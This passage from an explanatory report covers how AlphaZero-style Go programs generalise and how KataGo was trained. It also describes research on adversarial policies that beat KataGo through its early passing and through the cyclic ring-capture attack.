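For a fixed amount of training computation, a network can be too small to make good use of it or too large to finish learning. Neumann and Gros found that the best size grew as the computation to the power of about 0.6, so with ten times the computation, the best network was about four times as large. If the same rule applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger with the same total computation but networks up to a hundred times larger. Both programs improved little over long final stretches of training, which is consistent with this. But Neumann and Gros used simple networks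 on much smaller games, and they caution that the rule might not carry over.

A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, which leaves time for fewer visits. In another experiment with Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave all the agents the same computation per move, so the smallest networks could make up to a hundred times as many visits as the largest. Larger networks played better despite searching less, but only up to a certain size. This limit was higher when the agents had more computation per move. The best use of limited thinking time was therefore a mixture of network and search, as it had been for AlphaGo.

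### Six billion positions out of 2 × 10^170

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions counting repeats. Its 29 million self-play games contained a similar number, about 5.8 billion if they averaged 200 moves. The searches during those games made up to 1,600 visits per move, or about 9 × 10^12 in all, though the network did not train directly on the positions they examined.

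| | Number | Legal positions for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 4.6 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^162 |
| Positions in training | 6 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^160 |
| Visits during self-play | 9 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^157 |

The network is far too small to be a lookup table, even for its own training data. At 32 bits per weight, it holds about 1.5 billion bits. Storing one preferred move for each of 6 billion positions would take about eight bits per position, which adds up to more than 30 times what the network holds.

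AlphaGo Zero's network can only approximate the true values of Go positions, so it compresses them only in a loose sense, since a compressed file normally lets a computer restore the original exactly. A network of this size could not restore the values exactly for an arbitrary game either. There are 2^(2 × 10^170) ways to label every legal position as a win or a loss, but a network with 1.5 billion bits has at most 2^(1.5 × 10^9) possible settings, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of the labellings. A network can do well in Go because the true labels follow from a few simple rules and have many regularities.

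A minimax program a few pages long is, in one sense, a perfect compression of the values of all Go positions. It would give the correct value of every position, but it would take far too long to run. The network mainly saves computation, since it needs only billions of multiplications to give an answer, though that answer may be wrong.

The black group in the corner diagram near the start of this report shows one kind of regularity. Its six stones and two eyes occupy eight points, and the group is alive whatever is on the other 353. There are 3^353, or about 3 × 10^168, ways to fill those points, including illegal arrangements. A network that recognises the two eyes has learned something that applies to all of these arrangements.

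A convolutional network's design helps it find such regularities. Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaZero preprint that the network applies the same weights everywhere on the board, which matches Go because its rules are also the same everywhere. The network's layers combine each point with its neighbours, which suits Go because liberties depend on adjacent points. Symmetry contributes much less to the compression, because treating rotations, reflections and swapped colours as the same position would divide the number of positions by at most 16, leaving more than 10^169.

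Other facts about a position are harder to break into small patterns, such as whether a ladder works or who wins a fight between two large groups. The result of such a fight can depend on an exact count of liberties spread over many points. A network may learn a rule that works for the usual shapes and fails for unusual ones.

### Positions unlike those in training

Training reduces the average loss over the positions that self-play produces. If one in a million of those positions is of a certain kind, even the largest possible squared error, 4, adds only 0.000004 to the average. Errors on such positions therefore have little effect on training, and errors on positions that never occur have none. Tests on new self-play games have the same limitation, because those games contain the same kinds of positions in about the same proportions.

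Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how errors depend on how often a position occurs. They ranked the positions in AlphaZero agents' Connect Four games from most to least common. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a language. The nth most common position appeared about 1/n as often as the most common one, so a great many positions were very rare.

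Neumann and Gros then compared the agents' evaluations with the exact values from a solver. The errors tended to be larger for rarer positions, which were less familiar to the agents. This is surprising because these positions mostly came late in the game, when fewer moves remain and the solver needed much less time to evaluate them.

Larger networks reduced the errors in Connect Four, but in checkers and in Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, agents became stronger and then weaker as their networks grew. In these two games, many lines of play lead to a small set of endings, so some late positions occur very often even though little depends on them. The largest networks evaluated these endings more accurately and the more important early positions less accurately.

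These experiments show that an AlphaZero-style program can be accurate mainly on the kinds of positions that occur in its own games. They used small networks on games much simpler than Go, so they don't measure how large AlphaGo Zero's errors were on rare positions. Self-play adds variety through random opening moves and noise, but both sides share a network and mostly avoid moves it rates as bad. If the network wrongly evaluates a type of position that neither side ever plays toward, the games provide no evidence of the mistake.

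Search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. These may be too deep in the tree, as Huang suggested they were when AlphaGo made its mistake against Lee Sedol. From 2022, researchers trained opponents specifically to find positions where search fails to correct the network's error.

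## KataGo and the open programs, 2017 to 2026

DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but not the programs. Other programmers implemented these methods and released their own programs for free. The researchers who attacked Go programs from 2022 onward used these open programs.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017 and relied on volunteers for computing power. According to the project page, they installed a small program that played games on their computers and contributed them to the training. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level.

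*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which used a 20-block network and became superhuman after nine days of training on 2,000 GPUs. The full run lasted 16 days and produced about 20 million games.

An earlier version of ELF OpenGo played four of the world's top 30 professionals in 2018, including Shin Jinseo, then ranked fifth. It won all 20 games. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 visits, while the professionals had no time limit. The longest game lasted more than six hours. The same version beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open program, by 980 games to 18.

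Leela Zero later overtook ELF OpenGo, helped by including games from ELF's networks in its training. Leela Zero's final network had twice as many blocks as ELF's.

### KataGo's savings

David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo in 2019. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that DeepMind had kept its method simple to show how well it worked without refinements. That left many easy improvements for others to find.

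Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is equivalent to 1.4 years on a single GPU, compared with about 74 years for ELF. Measured by the number and size of network evaluations, KataGo also used about a fiftieth as much computation. KataGo won 60% of the games in a 400-game match with both programs using 1,600 visits per move.

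Part of the saving came from starting with a small network. KataGo's first network had six blocks and needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as the final 20-block one. It reached strong amateur level within 18 hours. Larger networks trained on the same games and replaced the smaller ones once they had caught up.

To measure the other techniques, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time.

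| Technique left out | Elo points lost | Training time needed for the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search | 87 | 1.37 times as long |
| Forced visits and pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

These factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks the true figure is higher, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Some of the remaining difference from ELF may come from how the two programs were built.

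### Varying the amount of search

Each self-play game gives the policy head a training target on every turn, but it gives the value head only one result. The policy head needs long searches, because short ones rarely find a better move than the network's first choice. The value head would benefit from more games, even if shorter searches made the moves slightly worse.

KataGo mixes the two. It picks a quarter of the turns at random for a full search, which grows the tree to 1,000 positions, and stops at 200 on all the others. Only turns with a full search go into the training data. (During the first two days, the limits were 600 and 100.)

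Suppose a game lasts 200 moves. Full searches on every turn would take 200,000 visits, but the mixture takes

50 × 1,000 + 150 × 200 = 80,000.

The same computation therefore produces 2.5 games instead of one, which gives fewer training positions (125 instead of 200) but more independent results. Wu compared the mixture with five fixed limits between 100 and 600, and training was faster with the mixture than with any of them.

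### Forced visits and pruning

KataGo adds random noise to its prior probabilities, as AlphaGo Zero did, but Wu noticed that this often failed to find good moves. If the first evaluation after a move was bad, the search dropped the move before reaching the positions that would have shown its value.

KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to every move it has tried at least once:

minimum visits = √(2PN),

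where P is the move's prior probability, including the noise, and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a prior of 2% gets at least 6 of the first 900 visits and 12 of the first 3,600. The square root makes the forced share shrink as the search continues.

Most of the moves KataGo is forced to explore are bad, and a network trained on the raw visit counts would learn to play them. After the search, KataGo subtracts the forced visits that its ordinary selection rule would not have made given the search's final values. This removes useless moves from the training target but lets good discoveries keep their visits. AlphaZero had no such correction, so its network also learned the noise that helped it explore.

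### Global pooling

Convolutional layers carry information across the board slowly, but the right local move in Go often depends on distant parts of the board. In a ko fight, for example, it depends on how many threats each player has elsewhere.

Each layer of the network calculates many numbers for every point. In two or three of KataGo's blocks, the network calculates the average and maximum of some of these numbers over the whole board and uses the results to adjust its calculations at every point. For example, one of the numbers might be 1 at each of four possible ko threats and 0 everywhere else. The maximum would be 1, which means there is a threat somewhere, and the average would be 4/361, which indicates how many there are. Nobody assigns the numbers these meanings, which come from training.

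Averages and maximums don't preserve locations, so they can indicate that threats exist but not which distant stones are connected. To determine that, the network still has to pass information from point to point through many layers. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a very small six-block network released in 2025 has too few layers to take in the whole board. It may therefore be unusually weak in fights between very large groups, which are already difficult for Go networks in general.

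### Predicting ownership and score

Suppose Black misjudges a group of ten stones, loses it, and loses the game by five points. AlphaZero's value head is trained only on the fact that Black lost, so it needs many such games to learn which part of the board caused the loss.

KataGo's network also predicts who will own each of the 361 points at the end of the game and what the final score will be. If it predicts that a group of ten stones will live and the group dies, the ownership prediction is wrong at those ten points, so training corrects the network's evaluation of that part of the board. Leaving out these predictions lowered KataGo's Elo rating more than leaving out any other technique. They still helped after the network had reached about professional strength, which suggests that they do more than speed up learning the basics.

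For a similar reason, KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction to choose a move, but learning to make it gives the network more information from each game.

The score prediction also changed how KataGo plays. Unlike AlphaGo, it takes the margin into account, because its search adds a small bonus to the value of a finished game:

value = ±1 + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/19),

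where x is the final lead in points and x₀ is the lead that the network expected when the search began. Finishing 10 points better than expected adds about 0.12, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. KataGo will therefore take extra points when they are safe but has little reason to gamble for them. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz in 2026 that the point estimates immediately made KataGo more useful for study than earlier programs, because people judge positions by counting points.

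### Games from unusual positions

Wu also tried to widen the range of positions in the training data. KataGo plays on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, under different rules and with different komi. Handicap stones are used in 5% of games. In another 5%, the program considers three to ten random moves at some point in the opening, plays the best of them and adjusts komi to make the game fair again. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move, which can be a very bad one, and records the best reply.

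Wu's main aim was to make KataGo better at analysing amateur games, which are full of positions that strong players would never reach. He expected little effect on its playing strength.

These variations expose the network to many kinds of mistakes. They are much less likely to produce a particular large structure that takes dozens of moves to build, especially one both players would normally avoid. A few random moves followed by good play soon lead back to fairly ordinary Go.

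### The public training run

KataGo's early training runs used computers Wu had access to, partly through Jane Street. The last of these runs ended in June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, it also produced a 15-block network almost as strong as ELF's 20-block one.

On 28 November 2020, Wu started a new run from where the old one had stopped, and later opened it to volunteers. By July 2026, 1,413 people had contributed 95.3 million self-play games and about 4.7 billion training positions, according to KataGo's training site. Wu told Go Magic that he was probably proudest of getting the public run to work.

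The networks grew during the run, but the number of blocks is only a rough guide to their size, because the design changed too.

| Date | Network | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 60 blocks | Replaced the 40-block network for self-play |
| March 2023 | 18 nested blocks | First network of a new, faster design in the public run |
| May 2024 | 28 nested blocks | Stronger than the 18-block series in equal time |
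| March 2026 | 28 nested blocks | Trained by a contributor with a new optimizer |
| April 2026 | 40 nested blocks | Highest-rated network as of July |

A nested block contains smaller residual blocks. According to KataGo's *Releases* page, this design makes learning faster and more effective. An early 18-block version was about as strong as the 60-block network but took less time per position. A faster network allows more visits in the same time, and each doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points, according to the training site. A network that takes twice as long to evaluate a position therefore has to gain at least that much to be worth using.

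The two networks from 2026 came from a researcher known as hzy, working with the company ZhiziGo. The March network learned mostly from games the public run had already collected. Its main novelty was the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights based on measured errors. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 describe one new optimizer, Muon, as training much faster than any the project had used before. The April network was larger, and KataGo soon began using it to generate self-play games.

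The May release also let developers train transformers, but the playing program could not run them until a summer release added support. According to that release's notes, transformers are generally much stronger than KataGo's earlier networks for the same computation. AI Sensei switched its analysis service to the strongest transformer, kept the same number of playouts, and reported significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed.

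The ratings on KataGo's training site come only from games between KataGo networks and, according to the site, may be slightly inflated. They measure progress against opponents trained on much the same data, so a mistake that all the networks share would barely affect the ratings.

### Why ladders were difficult

Ladders were one such shared mistake in the early programs. Here is a ladder in the lower left corner of a full board:

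```
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  B  .  .  .
4   .  .  B  W  W  B  .
3   .  B  W  W  B  .  .
2   .  .  B  B  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

Black has just played at f4, which leaves the white group with one liberty, e5. If White extends to e5, the group has two liberties, e6 and f5. Black fills e6, and the group is in atari again. White extends to f5, Black plays g5, and the pattern continues, forming a staircase of stones towards the opposite corner. If nothing is in the way, White reaches the edge of the board and Black captures 32 stones on the 56th move.

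If there is a white stone at q16, four lines in from both edges of the opposite corner (Go coordinates skip the letter i), the staircase runs into it. On the 43rd move the white group connects to that stone and has three liberties, so Black can no longer put it in atari with one move. White escapes, and Black is left with a long line of scattered stones that are easy to attack. Starting the chase is then a terrible mistake, even though it wins a large group without the stone at q16 and the lower left corner looks exactly the same in both cases.

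Human beginners learn to follow the staircase in their heads, because every move is forced and there is only one line to read. Tree search is badly suited to this. Facebook AI (2019) points out that even when each correct move has a high probability, the probability of choosing all of them is low. At 95% per move, the chance of following all 56 moves is 0.95^56, or about 6%. A search can still reach the end by spending enough visits on the line, but something has to keep directing visits there.

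Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. It improved overall but unevenly, and it got worse for a while each time they reduced the learning rate. It still made mistakes late in training. Raising the number of visits from 1,600 to 6,400 reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

The professionals who lost to ELF sometimes benefited from this weakness. The program's estimate of its chances occasionally fell sharply, and Tian and colleagues cite ladders as one example of the cause. None of the players could hold on to the advantage, so the 20–0 score did not reveal this serious flaw in the program's play.

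Facebook AI thinks that ELF learned ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra step. Tian and colleagues likewise suspect that convolutional networks memorise particular situations because nothing in their design helps them represent the general rule. This explanation fits the slow and uneven progress, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

Wu avoided the problem by having ordinary code read out the ladders before the network evaluates a position. The network's input then marks stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and on the two previous turns, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. AlphaGo had used similar features, but AlphaGo Zero had not.

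This works well for ladders because a short program can recognise and follow them. Other long fights have more branches, and no equally simple program can decide who wins. Wu's test removed the ladder features along with those for liberties and safe groups, so the 161-point loss doesn't measure the effect of the ladder features alone.

### Starting from positions chosen by hand

KataGo also misjudged some variations of the flying dagger, an opening sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. The sequence starts with an invasion at the 3-3 point, underneath an enemy stone on the 4-4 point, and can develop into a fight over a large part of the board. No simple feature could indicate which side was winning, so Wu started some self-play games from positions in the sequence.

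Ordinary self-play can preserve such a mistake because the search rarely explores a move with a very low prior, so the training games contain few examples of it working. Starting games from the position after the neglected move makes both sides play out what follows, and the results can correct the evaluation.

Wu tried a more extreme version in 2019 on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 18th century. The problem fills the whole board, and players had argued about its solution for generations. One player has more than a dozen stones in atari, but capturing them too early loses a larger fight. This situation is so rare that a network trained only on ordinary games was, according to Wu, "basically hopeless" at it.

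Wu trained a network for a week on games that all began from this problem. About halfway through, it began playing moves he had not seen in any human analysis. Volunteers continued the training for nearly a year, and Thomas Redecker and other researchers used the resulting networks to revise the accepted solution. The standard design could therefore learn to handle the position quite well given enough relevant games, but it had no way to detect that its training lacked them.

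Specialised training can also make a network worse at things it could already do. A KataGo network trained for several months only on 9 × 9 became one of the strongest available for that size, but according to the *Extra Networks* page, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes accurately. The main run therefore has to mix corrective examples with ordinary games.

Morse told Lantz that members of an online computer Go group collect positions in which KataGo makes a real error, usually in very complicated life-and-death situations, so that the developers can train the program on them.

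## Training a program to beat one opponent, 2020 to 2022, and the passing exploit

Researchers can train one program solely to beat another, called the victim, instead of collecting the victim's mistakes by hand. The program they train learns an adversarial policy. It doesn't have to be good at the game in general, and the best-known early examples played very badly.

### Robots that win by falling over

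*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the idea with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained both robots by self-play. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained.

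Keeping the runner fixed makes the attacker's problem much simpler. In ordinary self-play, both players keep changing. An attacker facing a fixed runner can treat it as part of the simulated world, like gravity or the floor, and learn by trial and error what works.

The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner usually fell over too, without any contact between them. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a runner whose input always showed its opponent in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker was really doing.

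| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helped the runner against the normal blocker but made it play much worse against the adversarial one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The adversarial blocker had found specific body positions that made the runner's network choose bad movements.

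Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against this blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got a new blocker that won at least as often as the old one had. This one lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a fixed player measures how much the best possible opponent can gain against it:

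exploitability = best opponent's average result − result under perfect play by both sides.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the opponent averages +0.25 per game. Perfect play by both sides averages 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

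Nobody can calculate the best strategy against a Go program, because that would take an exhaustive search. But any trained opponent gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, which is how far the best strategy's win rate would exceed that of a perfect player facing another perfect player. With a half-point komi, one colour always wins under perfect play, so two perfect players who take each colour equally often would each win 50% of their games. If an opponent playing each colour equally often wins 99% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is at least 49 percentage points.

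High exploitability is not surprising in itself. If a program always answers the same position with the same move, an opponent who can steer it into one losing mistake can win every game. Nobody knew how hard such mistakes would be to find in a top Go program. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to play that no opponent can exploit, and it seemed possible that tens of millions of games had brought KataGo close to that.

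### Two earlier tests on Go programs

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2020, describes a way to train an opponent to approximate the best response to a given program. The method is the same as AlphaZero's, except that the search takes the given program's replies from that program's own policy. In Go, the method exploited a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

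That copy had never played a human or KataGo, so its strength is unclear. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) later estimated it indirectly, from the copy's ratings relative to GNU Go and Pachi and from a chain of AlphaGo versions leading back to the one that played Lee Sedol. The estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human, depending on the comparison.

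Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for individual positions instead of training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that make no difference, usually deep inside one player's territory. In one example, Black could capture a large white group, and KataGo found the right move. After one such stone of each colour was added, KataGo, using 50 visits, chose to save four black stones instead.

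Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits as an examiner to check thousands of positions automatically. They accepted an added stone as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The attack succeeded if the program under test had played well in the original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 points. Each game had about 600,000 possible altered positions, and a quick calculation ruled out more than 99% of them without using the examiner.

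When tested without search, KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Taiwanese program CGI each made at least one such mistake in more than 90% of the games. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a losing mistake after one added stone | After up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 84% | 100% |
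| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Search began to help only at 50 visits, which is still a small number, since KataGo's self-play used up to 1,500.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, reviewed 100 of the altered positions. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the positions. They recognised all the mistakes made by a raw network, but only 70% of those made with search.

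One cause was the recent-move information that had also helped the 2014 networks predict expert moves. The added stones became the latest moves in the network's input and hid the move that KataGo needed to answer. When Lan and colleagues averaged the raw network's output over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%.

These mistakes are real, but an opponent in a game can't add stones for both sides at will. Lan and colleagues had no method for leading a program into such a position by ordinary play.

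### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, using only legal moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and use its output, but had no access to the weights. Anyone with a copy of KataGo has at least that much access.

The attacking program, or adversary, learned much as KataGo had, from games played with tree search. But it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it trained only on positions from its own turns. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo's moves.

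The search needed a change too. An AlphaZero-style search uses the same network for both sides and favours the opponent's best replies, so a trap that a good player would avoid looks worthless. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead picks a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a move wins if KataGo replies badly and loses otherwise, and KataGo's network gives the bad reply a probability of 90%. Minimax assumes the good reply and values the move at −1. The adversary's search values it at about

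0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

This is an accurate model of KataGo's raw network but not of KataGo with search, which often corrects the network's first choice. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that runs a full KataGo search every time it predicts KataGo's reply. This version is much slower, because if the adversary makes 200 visits and KataGo makes 64, a single move can take 200 × 64 = 12,800 visits.

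The adversary started from random weights, partly because starting from a copy of KataGo's might have produced only a stronger Go player. A random player loses every game against KataGo, which would normally leave it nothing to learn from. But the adversary's network, like KataGo's, also learned to predict ownership and score, so even a lost game provided useful information. The adversary also began against a weaker opponent. KataGo's project keeps its old networks online, and the adversary worked through six of them, moving to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games.

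| | Adversary | KataGo (the final victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the network | 6 | 40 |
| Training games | 92,000 | 57 million |
| Days of training on one V100 GPU | 20 | at least 15,900 |

The attack therefore took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. This small amount of computation matters as much as the win rate, because anyone could eventually beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. Wang and colleagues also had human amateurs play the adversary to check that it was not simply better at Go than KataGo. The amateurs won, even though the adversary beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

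### How the adversary won

The adversary surrounded one corner of the board and let KataGo take the rest. It then placed stones inside KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo's network estimated that KataGo had won, and KataGo passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scored the board with the stones still on it.

The games used KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes enemy stones at the end of a game only from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups. These groups are safe even if their owner never answers an attack. KataGo had passed before enclosing its area with pass-alive groups.

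In an example with invented numbers, each side has 80 stones on the board, and KataGo is White with a komi of 6.5. Thirty of the adversary's stones enclose 90 empty points in its corner. The other 50 are scattered through KataGo's area and touch every empty region there.

| | Adversary | KataGo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scoring, dead stones removed | 30 + 90 = 120 | 80 + 50 + 111 + 6.5 = 247.5 | KataGo wins by 127.5 |
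| Computer scoring, all stones count | 80 + 90 = 170 | 80 + 6.5 = 86.5 | Adversary wins by 83.5 |

The 111 empty points in KataGo's area count for neither player under computer scoring because they border both colours. KataGo could have avoided the loss by capturing the scattered stones before passing, which would not have lowered its score under area scoring.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games that the adversary played against KataGo without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own network predicted the final score to within about 2 points, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo's network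 had not learned to do this because its self-play games contained almost nothing like them.

Even simple programs could trigger the weakness. A hand-written program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo took Black and used no search, mostly because of komi. An older 20-block KataGo network, the adversary's first victim, lost every game without search to a program that played entirely at random. But only the trained adversary won consistently with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

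It was also a specialist. As it trained against the newest network, its win rate against the 20-block one fell to around 20%.

### Results with and without search

The 2022 and 2023 versions of Wang and colleagues' paper report similar win rates for the adversary against KataGo's raw network, but very different ones against KataGo with search. The table gives the win rates for each of the adversary's two search methods.

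| Version | KataGo's visits per move | Replies from KataGo's network | Replies from a full KataGo search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (raw network) | 99.9% | |
| 2022 | 32 | 80% | over 99% |
| 2022 | 64 | 54% | 49% |
| 2022 | 128 | | below 10% |
| 2023 | 1 (raw network) | 99.9% | |
| 2023 | 8 | 15% | 88% |
| 2023 | 16 | | 8% |

The 54% required 4,096 visits per move from the adversary. In the 2023 tests, giving the adversary more visits did not help.

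Search probably worked so well here because two passes in a row end the game. When KataGo's search tries a pass followed by an opponent's pass, it gets the exact result from the rules instead of relying on the network's evaluation, so a single visit to that ending reveals the loss. Few of a network's other mistakes are only two moves away from an exact result.

The 2022 paper estimated that KataGo played like a top-100 European player without search and like the best humans when it used 64 visits. The 2023 version rated KataGo without search as a weak professional and estimated that it became superhuman at around 128 visits. By either estimate, the passing exploit rarely worked when KataGo played at a superhuman level.

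### The dispute over scoring

Human players would remove the dead stones and score these games as wins for KataGo. If they disagreed about which stones were dead, they could resume play or call a referee. Lan and colleagues objected in their own paper that programs normally apply the Tromp-Taylor rules only after capturing all the dead stones, so by any realistic judgement the adversary had lost.

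Some people also suspected that KataGo had passed because it was set to be polite to human opponents. One of its optional settings for playing against people encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over, and it can also propose which stones are dead.

Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched all these options off, and that most of their games used a command for matches between programs, which doesn't support the options. They had configured KataGo for the same rules that determined the winner. Its network takes the rules as part of its input and had trained on this set at least as often as any other. Wu estimated that the set made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% if sets with slightly different ko and suicide rules count as the same.

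The reply answers the charge that the test was unfair to KataGo. A program that is given the rules and estimates its chances of winning at over 99% one move before it loses has made a serious error. But the error was about when to stop playing. KataGo correctly identified which stones were dead and who controlled the board, which is what matters to human players. The exploit is therefore weak evidence that KataGo misjudges life and death, and it would not help anyone beat KataGo under human rules.

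### The patch

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a simple addition to KataGo's code. After the search, the patched program may not pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also may not play inside that territory, since filling its own eyes could eventually kill its groups. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program, which confirmed that it had been winning only through KataGo's early passes.

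The patch makes the program keep playing long after a game is decided, which is tedious for a human opponent. It also prevents the program from passing in a seki, where neither side should fill the shared liberties. In one position that Wang and colleagues describe, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched program has to play into the seki, loses its stones there and ends up 25.5 points behind. An adversary trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it could not beat unpatched KataGo.

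The patch for passing did not correct the network's evaluations. Wang and colleagues froze the patched program and trained a new adversary against it from random weights, beginning with a much weaker KataGo network as the opponent and gradually adding search. The new adversary learned to capture large groups of KataGo's stones, and it beat KataGo with or without the patch.

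## The cyclic attack, 2022 to 2023

The new adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) call this the cyclic attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, because the captured group forms a loop. Several of them work at FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. The attack captures stones on the board, so unlike the passing exploit it also wins under human rules. It works even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

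### How a ring dies

Here is a simplified example of the last stage, in the middle of a larger board:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  x  W  W  W  y  B  W
W  B  W  .  W  .  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

White's inner group has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. Suppose the outer white stones are safe too. The 20 black stones then form one group with two liberties, x and y. If White plays x, Black can't save the ring by playing y, because that would be suicide. White plays y next and captures all 20 stones, which changes the margin by at least 40 points.

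By this stage Black cannot save the ring, even with the next move. Earlier, Black could have saved it by connecting it to a living group, capturing part of the outer wall or making two eyes. The attack works because KataGo does not play any of these moves while they are still possible.

Wang and colleagues checked that the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a ring and broke it by recolouring one or two stones, chosen so that the score, the liberties and the best move stayed almost the same. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. Wu suspects that the network counts some of a ring's liberties more than once.

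A ring needs space. The adversary built rings and won games on boards of 12 × 12 and larger, but not on smaller ones.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and 6-dan amateur, analysed a typical game for the paper, and FAR AI's *Game analysis* includes the full record. In that game, the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against a late but not final version of the adversary, which used 600.

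The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have had a large advantage in that position.

The adversary began at move 20 to form a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, though these stones were dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this later helped the attack. KataGo was already so strong in the centre that it could apparently ignore several white moves there safely.

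At move 74, the adversary started to use its dead stones. KataGo's stones around them were forming a ring, and over the next hundred or so moves the adversary surrounded that ring.

KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189 and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a suitable move. KataGo played elsewhere, after which it had no defence. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

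The four stones inside KataGo's ring were dead, unlike the inner group in the diagram. A living group is safer for the attacker, because the defender can't escape by capturing it, but dead stones also work if the defender never captures them.

### KataGo's estimates before the capture

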